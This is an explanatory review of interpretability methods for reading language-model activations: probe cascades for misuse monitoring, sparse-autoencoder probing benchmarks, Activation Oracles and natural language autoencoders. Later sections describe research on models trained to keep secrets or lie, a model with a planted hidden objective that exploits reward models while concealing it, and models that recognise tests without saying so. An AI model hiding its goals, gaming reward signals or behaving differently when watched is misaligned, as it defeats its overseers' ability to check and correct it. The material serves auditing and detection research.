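score ≥ t₂          attack
```

To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a policy that sends every request to the language model. They then moved requests back to the probe from both ends of the ranking, each time choosing the end that added less error per call avoided. This calculation needs the correct labels and the language model's answers for a set of validation examples, so a cascade also needs labelled data.

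The best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than either monitor alone, which is possible because the two make different mistakes. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on requests to which it gave extreme scores. The share sent to Flash is 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix, but either would save most of the cost of running Flash on every request. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error ranges are wide and overlap, and because the researchers plotted test results for a range of thresholds, which may make the best cascade look better than it is.

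### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

Anthropic uses probes for a different question, whether a conversation gives someone harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get labelled data, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with, and uses it to generate synthetic conversations. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers replaced the original yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a larger classifier, and both kinds of label worked about equally well.

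Unlike the Gemini probes, Anthropic's probe also reads the answer while the model is writing it. It has to output a probability at every token, but each label describes a whole conversation. If two conversations start with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared beginning, because the same activations have both labels.

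Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by counting some tokens more than others during training. They first average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray token can't set off an alarm. Call the average zₜ. The loss for a conversation is then

```
loss = Σ weightₜ × cross-entropy(label, zₜ)
weightₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)
```

If z is −4 at a harmless beginning and 4 at a harmful passage, a position in the passage counts about 3,000 times as much as one at the beginning. The probe can therefore score the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. In a conversation labelled harmless, a confident false alarm also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. Using both the averaging and the weighting worked better than using either alone on a fixed set of about 7,000 conversations from adversarial testing.

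The score at each token is still a linear function of the activations. The probe reads all the model's layers instead of one, and using fewer layers made it less effective. Saving every layer would take up far more space, so the Anthropic team regenerates activations during training, while Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk.

A probe that reads every layer still takes little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that one on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for the separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

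Anthropic's cascade gives the probe a different role from Google's. A high probe score never leads to a refusal without a second check. The system passes the conversation to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A probe that refused users directly would need a higher threshold, because at this one it would refuse all 5.5%. At the attack rate assumed earlier, one in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 attacks and 500 refusals, so at most a fifth of the refusals would be justified even if the system caught every attack.

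The full system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that reads every conversation, and an eighth as much as a cascade of two language models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the system would add about 1% to compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports that refusals fell from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05%. The cascade of two language models refused slightly less, at 0.036%, so the probe mainly reduced compute and made the system harder to get past. In the paper's separate tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

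Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the mistakes of the probe and the Haiku classifier are more independent of each other than those of two language-model classifiers. This explains why combining them helps, although the researchers chose the weights in that comparison using the same data they tested on. Determined attackers can still get past the probes and language-model monitors at both companies.

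Developers can also use probes during training. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a method that the interpretability company Goodfire announced in November 2026. It uses probe signals to reward a model for reaching an answer in the right way as well as for getting it right. Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones, and it works only on internal concepts that researchers have already identified.

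## A benchmark of 113 tasks: whether sparse autoencoders save labels

The Gemini probes needed nine datasets to answer one question. If someone had already split the model's activations into separate, recognisable features, a new question would need only enough labelled examples to find the right ones. Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn such features from unlabelled text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 yes-or-no questions and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

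### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

```
f  = ReLU(E x + c)
x̂  = D f + d
```

E and D are learned matrices, and c and d are learned constants. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the columns form the dictionary. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a constant plus a sum of the few columns whose entries in f are not zero. A feature is an entry of f together with its column of D.

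Training uses activations from a large amount of ordinary text and minimises

```
‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)
```

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity loss, which pushes most entries towards zero on the assumption that any one text involves only a few of the many concepts a model represents. Some newer designs penalise the number of non-zero entries instead, or keep only the largest few.

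None of this needs labels, but the resulting features have no names. Researchers usually give a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a short description.

To train a probe on the features, Kantamneni and colleagues passed each text's last-token activation through the encoder. For every feature, they calculated how far its average differed between the two classes:

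```
differenceᵢ = | average of fᵢ over positives − average of fᵢ over negatives |
```

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to those alone.

A rough calculation shows why this might save labels. One dictionary used in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* has 16,384 features, of which about 408 are active at a time. Suppose the features fire independently and equally often. With two positive and two negative texts, about ten features would be active on both positives and neither negative by chance. With five of each, the expected number is about 0.0001, so ten labelled texts would be enough to pick out a feature that matched the question, provided the dictionary had one. Real features are harder to separate, because texts with the same label often share a topic or format too.

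### The datasets and the baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled the 113 datasets from existing collections and included many they expected to be hard. The questions include whether a headline was on the front page, whether a message is spam, whether one sentence follows from another and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The texts were between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set had 1,945 examples. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

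They compared the new probes with five methods that use raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on only the main directions along which the activations vary
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

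### Whether a sixth method improves the choice

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much sparse autoencoder probes add for a researcher who already has these five methods. They call this test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. Then they added the sparse autoencoder probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC is the benefit of having the new method.

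Comparing the best test scores would have been misleading, because adding a method that is no better than the others still raises the best score on average. Suppose two methods both have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The higher of the two scores will average 0.911. The lead researchers describe making this mistake in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Sparse autoencoders seemed to do better on some noisy datasets until the researchers began choosing methods on validation data.

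This test is imperfect because every extra probe is another chance to do well on the validation data by luck. But the baselines also did better when the researchers directly compared the best probe of each kind.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for sparse autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Adding to the five baselines | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC fell slightly |
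| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding to the five baselines | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Adding to the five baselines | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

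The last two comparisons are direct because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it could not be used to choose a method.

With very few labels, the case that matters most here, several methods often had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of the sparse autoencoder, so they chose it often, but average performance still did not improve. Sparse autoencoder probes did outperform the other methods on some datasets, but a researcher with only a handful of labels cannot reliably tell which ones.

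Simpler methods do help when labels are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* studies spam detection with only one to ten spam emails for training. Using 1,750 legitimate emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. Doubling the spam with examples written by GPT-4o-mini raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Adding enough synthetic examples to multiply the spam by ten or twenty gave worse results, perhaps because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

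The shifted datasets show that a feature can be narrower than it looks. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The researchers had correctly selected the feature using a few labelled English examples, but those examples could not have revealed that it would fail in French.

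An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders when probes combined information from every token, and Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. On 60 of the datasets, the share on which the sparse autoencoder won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when its probe used each feature's highest value across tokens. But the baselines still used only the last token. Adding an attention probe to the baselines lowered the share to 8.7%.

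### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on the more practical question of whether a user's request is harmful. They expected a probe that uses a few features to pick up fewer confounds than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, and so to work better on new kinds of prompt.

They trained the probes for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training prompts.

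The dense probe was close to perfect even on the new prompts, and no single feature matched it. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the researchers fine-tuned them on conversations, which helped but did not close the gap. Part of the problem is that reconstruction loses information, since even a dense probe generally did slightly worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals. After these and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

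Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, replied that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test, because in his view it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they may not. A commenter on the 113-task study similarly suggested that a property such as "front-page headline" may combine many features, which would put a probe limited to 16 of them at a disadvantage. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so the gap still counts against sparse autoencoders. The gap also matters to anyone hoping to use them to save labels, whatever its cause.

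### Using features to inspect datasets and probes

The same researchers found sparse autoencoders more useful for finding problems in their data. In an early version of the DeepMind dataset, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. Nobody had thought to label this property, and Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed it using linear probes alone. They removed the confound before the main comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too.

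Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar confound in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of about 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature, which apparently tracked text length, scored about 0.99 on three of the benchmark's news-topic tasks. High scores on those three tasks are therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises the topic.

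Sparse autoencoder features also led the researchers to possible labelling errors in CoLA, one of the benchmarks used to test the grammaticality probe. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text was active on some sentences labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers had three language models vote on whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. The true error rate may be lower, because the models also classified "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, when it is unusual but grammatical English.

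Ordinary probes could find these problems too. The researchers ran their logistic regression for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. But they found sparse autoencoder features much easier to work with, since public tools provide descriptions for them. They also suspect that the ordinary method would miss a confound that was only the second or third strongest signal.

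Feature descriptions also make a probe's weights readable. On a dataset of fake news, one feature alone had an AUROC of 0.968, and its description was "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". From this, a developer would suspect that a probe using the feature detects a topic rather than falsehood. But the descriptions can be wrong. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was described as the names of researchers and scientific authors.

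Marks thinks editing a probe in this way is a better use for sparse autoencoders. In earlier work, he and his colleagues edited a classifier that guessed people's occupations from biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing labels that separated gender from occupation, which would be useful if such labels were impossible to collect. But deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, and Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder cases.

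### Newer dictionaries

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better with ample data, but the trend was not statistically significant. Work from 2026 has not changed this result much. The autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on SAEBench, a smaller benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. The new design in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reconstructed activations better than the original, but probes on its features were about equally accurate (93.71% versus 93.69%).

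*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, in one set-up on Gemma 2 2B, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across the 113 tasks with one feature and 0.86 with five.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is hard to judge on a real model because nobody knows the model's true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Ordinary linear probes detected those features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The probes were trained on two million labelled activations, so this comparison does not test how the methods perform when labels are scarce.

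Good scores can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The best single feature for each concept was about as accurate as in a fully trained autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. They start from the possibility that a model stores more concepts than its activations have entries (superposition). The directions for different concepts would then have to overlap.

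A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three concepts share two entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and that at most two are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The question is whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5. In the training data, the first and third concepts never occur together, so a probe that checks whether the first entry exceeds 0.5 is always right.

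| Active concepts | Strengths | Activation | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9, 0.8 | (0.9, 0.8) | Yes | Yes |
| Second and third | 0.8, 0.8 | (−0.8, 0) | No | No |
| First and third (new) | 0.9, 0.8 | (0.1, −0.8) | No | Yes |

The third concept cancels most of the first one's signal. Labelled examples of the new combination would not fully solve this, because the boundary between yes and no is now bent and no straight line fits it. But no other pair of these concepts can produce (0.1, −0.8), so someone who knew the three directions could still work out both strengths exactly.

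Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many entries an activation vector needs for linear and nonlinear methods to recover a model's concepts. If a model had a million concepts with 100 active at once, a nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 entries, while a linear one would need about 20,000. Activation vectors in many models have around 4,096 entries. These estimates leave out constant factors, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model has.

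In simulations, one method searched for the few dictionary entries that best explain each activation. Given the true directions, it answered about 97% of questions correctly on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions from unlabelled data, it still beat linear probes with up to 500 concepts (92% accuracy against 83%), but fell behind them with many more. Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes at any size. Replacing their encoder with the search hardly helped, because many of the directions in their dictionaries were wrong.

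Probes on the search's output averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight datasets using real activations from Gemma 2 2B, compared with 95.6% for ordinary linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. None of these datasets was designed to include new combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that was, so it is unclear how often this problem affects probes on real language models.

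## Activation Oracles: one trained model for many questions

A linear probe answers only the question that its labelled training examples define. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations and a written question, such as "Is this statement true?", and answer in words. Training such a model still requires labels, but its developers collect them once for many questions and hope that it will also answer questions they have no labels for.

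### From concept directions to typed questions

Vision researchers had earlier avoided collecting example images by deriving a concept's direction from text. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to give a picture and a fitting description similar vectors, so the vector for the words "a striped animal" can serve as a direction for stripes. Saurez and colleagues similarly used a language model's activation for a class's name as a probe, but this worked much better for animals than for emotions.

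In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) developed a way to ask whole questions about a model's activations. They used conversations in which a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message, told the assistant to take on a personality or obey a constraint. They paired activations from these conversations with questions whose answers followed from the system prompt. For example, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" might be "Formal and professional". They then fine-tuned a language model to answer the questions given only the activations.

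Researchers had mostly trained and tested such models on narrow sets of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to train one that could also answer questions very different from those in its training data.

### How an oracle takes in an activation

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the model whose activations it will describe. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations come from, then one placeholder for each activation, then the question. With three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be:

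```
Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?
```

The oracle processes this like any other text up to the end of its second layer. At that point, Karvonen and colleagues add a target activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

```
h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), with length 20, the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any length, including differences between two activations. It also discards the length of v, which a linear probe can use. The LatentQA method replaced h instead of adding to it, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, the activations grew 100,000 times longer during training.

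The oracle's remaining layers work as usual, and it writes an answer. A researcher who wants a score can instead compare the scores the oracle gives to possible next words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and takes the difference between the oracle's scores for those two words. The paper also asks the question with the words in the opposite order, because an oracle may favour whichever it read last.

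### One million training examples

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three kinds of data.

| Task | Examples | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |
| Yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets | 336,000 | Existing labels |
| Predicting nearby tokens | 600,000 | The text itself |

The seven datasets cover true and false statements, relations between things, sentiment, gender, whether one sentence follows from another, names mentioned in a text, and verb tense. To turn labels into questions, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 wordings for each task. If a dataset gave only the correct category, they used a wrong category in half the questions. A news story labelled as science might therefore be paired with the question "Is this article about Sports?" and the answer "No".

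In the third task, the oracle receives activations for a short run of tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B, on two types of Nvidia chip.

The oracle therefore moves the labelling to an earlier stage, before anyone asks it a question. Its training data includes statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, so it has already learned from labels for whether a statement is true. Of its million training examples, 400,000 have answers that someone had to supply or build into the data, whereas a probe often needs only a few hundred. An oracle takes far too much labelling to train for a single question, so it is worth training only if many people can reuse it for questions outside the original set.

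### Secrets, invented people and new datasets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B received coded instructions, followed them and refused to reveal them. The oracle recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. It had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

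These questions are open-ended, whereas a linear probe could only choose among words for which it had labelled examples. But an easier way to get some of these secrets is to have the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is". On two of three secret-keeping tests, the oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind, which don't use activations.

They also tested the oracle on questions with too few labels to train a probe. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. Often only three to five people shared an answer. For the open-weights models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. This is low, but linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset with enough examples to train them.

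More varied training helped. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate variety from quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One trained only on questions with known answers, while the other spent 60% of its examples on predicting nearby tokens. The second did better on most tests despite having far fewer labelled examples. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

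For a test closer to ordinary probing, the researchers held seven classification datasets out of training. Four came from the 113-task benchmark of Kantamneni and colleagues, including ones on headlines about China and on whether a historical figure is male. The trained oracles generalised to these datasets, while untrained copies stayed near chance, possibly because the untrained copies were sensitive to the format of the prompt. Some of the questions resembled ones in the training data, such as whether a text mentioned London and whether it was about a man. The test compared the oracles with untrained and more narrowly trained copies, so it doesn't show whether a developer should use an oracle instead of a linear probe.

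### Vague answers and answers from the text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on more realistic questions about a model's reasoning. The tests mostly used Qwen3-32B, without first training it to hide anything.

Many of the answers were too vague to be right or wrong. Jakkli and colleagues questioned the oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning, and a language model classified 49.4% of its answers as generic. One example is "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was working out how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

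A correct answer may also come from the text instead of the model's reasoning. More than half the training examples train the oracle to reconstruct nearby words, so it can recover a passage from the activations and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. For example, if the passage mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle's answer is uncertainty about modular arithmetic, a language model given only the passage could have produced the same answer.

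To rule this out, they wrote 25 pairs of puzzles in which one version lacked a key fact. They inserted identical neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", into the model's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. If the model had not detected the gap, though, its activations may have contained no information about it.

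The oracle could also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Jakkli and colleagues tested it on Qwen models that lie about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already has the facts, and its answers were as good or better without the activations. A linear probe does not have this problem, because it can't answer anything without an activation.

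Given four possible reasons why the model was about to change its approach, the oracle did pick the right one more often than a language model that read the same few words (66% compared with 47%). There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The oracle also did better than a language model at predicting the words around a point in the reasoning, which is close to its training task.

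The oracles were good at detecting small, deliberate changes to the activations. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction, the oracle detected it before a language model could find any change in the output. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may shift its activations in a similarly consistent way, which would help explain why the oracles did so well on the original tests.

### Oracles compared with linear probes

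In their one direct comparison with a probe, Jakkli and colleagues used moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B changed its answer after a hint about what the user preferred. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated the influenced answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so memorisation may explain some or all of its advantage.

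*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on a similar task. Their copy of the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. But using its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" as a score gave an AUROC of 0.83. They attribute the earlier poor result largely to this bias, but that can't fully explain it, since the earlier figure of 0.60 was also an AUROC. A developer would also need labelled examples to set the oracle's threshold, as with a probe.

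Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on individual tasks, using a set of hard questions about models' reasoning. In the clearest comparison available, these oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. A developer who already has labels therefore has little reason to train an oracle this way, because both methods need labels for each task and the oracle takes far more compute.

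An oracle can answer a new question without labelled data, but it is hard to know when to believe the answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal on any of four oracles. On one of them, the average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

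Listing 20 possible words and comparing the oracle's scores for them worked best. This raised accuracy on every oracle and more than doubled it on one. It also makes the oracle more like an ordinary classifier, since someone has to know the possible answers beforehand. Without such a list, the best method was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. Torrielli and colleagues needed five labelled secret words to tune this method.

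Choosing a layer can also require labelled data. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues had found that the halfway point worked better for their models on the same kind of task. Someone with a new question and no known answers would have no reliable way to choose a layer.

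If an oracle fails to report a concept, the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether the oracle can put it into words. A linear probe can check whether the activation contains the concept, but training the probe requires labelled examples. Those examples also show what the probe was trained to detect, while an oracle's interpretation of a term such as "high-stakes" depends on everything it has learned.

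Better training data has reduced some of these problems. Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about what a model would write next in its own reasoning, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose ones that were hard to answer from the earlier text. The new questions, along with activations from several layers and other changes, raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracle's answers became more specific, but it still often invented details.

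### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both the questions and their labels from training. Their method, developed at Anthropic, resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description in place of a list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target model.

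Write h for an activation, z for the verbaliser's text and R(z) for the reconstructor's output. Training minimises

```
loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²
```

and the researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

```
share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

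The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because there are no correct descriptions to train it on. It writes descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor get closer to the original. The reconstructor can't use information missing from the text, so the reward favours descriptions that include what matters most for reconstruction.

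The loss does not require readable English. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, including guesses at what a language model would use to predict the next words. They first trained both models on these summaries, which brought the share explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty to limit how far the verbaliser drifted. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The method needs no labels for any question, but it depends on text from another model.

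The verbaliser could also have encoded information in ways a reader would miss, such as the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The share explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

However, the descriptions often contain false claims about the text that the model was reading, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred across several tokens. These tests cover only claims about the input, which the researchers could check, although Anthropic's post for general readers,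 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

### Auditing without a question

A researcher investigating strange behaviour often doesn't know what to ask, and so doesn't know which examples to label for a probe. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the message contained any plausible clue, which suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language.

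For a more systematic test, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden objective. The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents that reward models share 52 strange preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit many of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the underlying cause of this behaviour.

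Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause even without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. The natural language autoencoder did not help when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because agents quickly found the invented documents with an ordinary search. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

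The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information from the invented documents. It sometimes named the fictional study even on generic prompts. As with the oracles and Chinese politics, it is hard to tell whether such information came from the activation or from what the verbaliser had learned. Either way, a mention of the study is a useful clue for an audit. The activations do seem to matter, because a verbaliser trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it did mention individual preferences.

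### Unspoken awareness of tests

The same researchers used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, which others have studied using linear probes. For each conversation, they took the descriptions for 50 random tokens in Opus 4.6's replies and had a language model check whether any referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

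The method flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's own text contained no mention of a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations.

The measure counts a conversation as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare mistakes can inflate the count. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, about 5% of conversations would count as aware through error alone. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's own text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, partly because the 50 tokens often did not cover the relevant passage.

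Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how much the situation seemed like a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the activations towards awareness of testing, the share of flagged conversations rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. The share therefore seems to rise and fall with the model's awareness, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model recognises 20% of tests. The researchers note that linear probes might detect unspoken awareness too.

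### The cost of a description

A description takes about 500 tokens to write. For a model with eight billion parameters, generating it would need

```
500 × 2 × 8 billion = 8 trillion operations
```

for one activation, while a linear probe on 4,096 entries needs about 8,000. That is a ratio of about a billion to one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the method is unsuitable for monitoring all of a product's traffic. Training is expensive as well. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours.

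The reconstructor may eventually help make cheaper tools, because it turns text into directions in activation space. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers.

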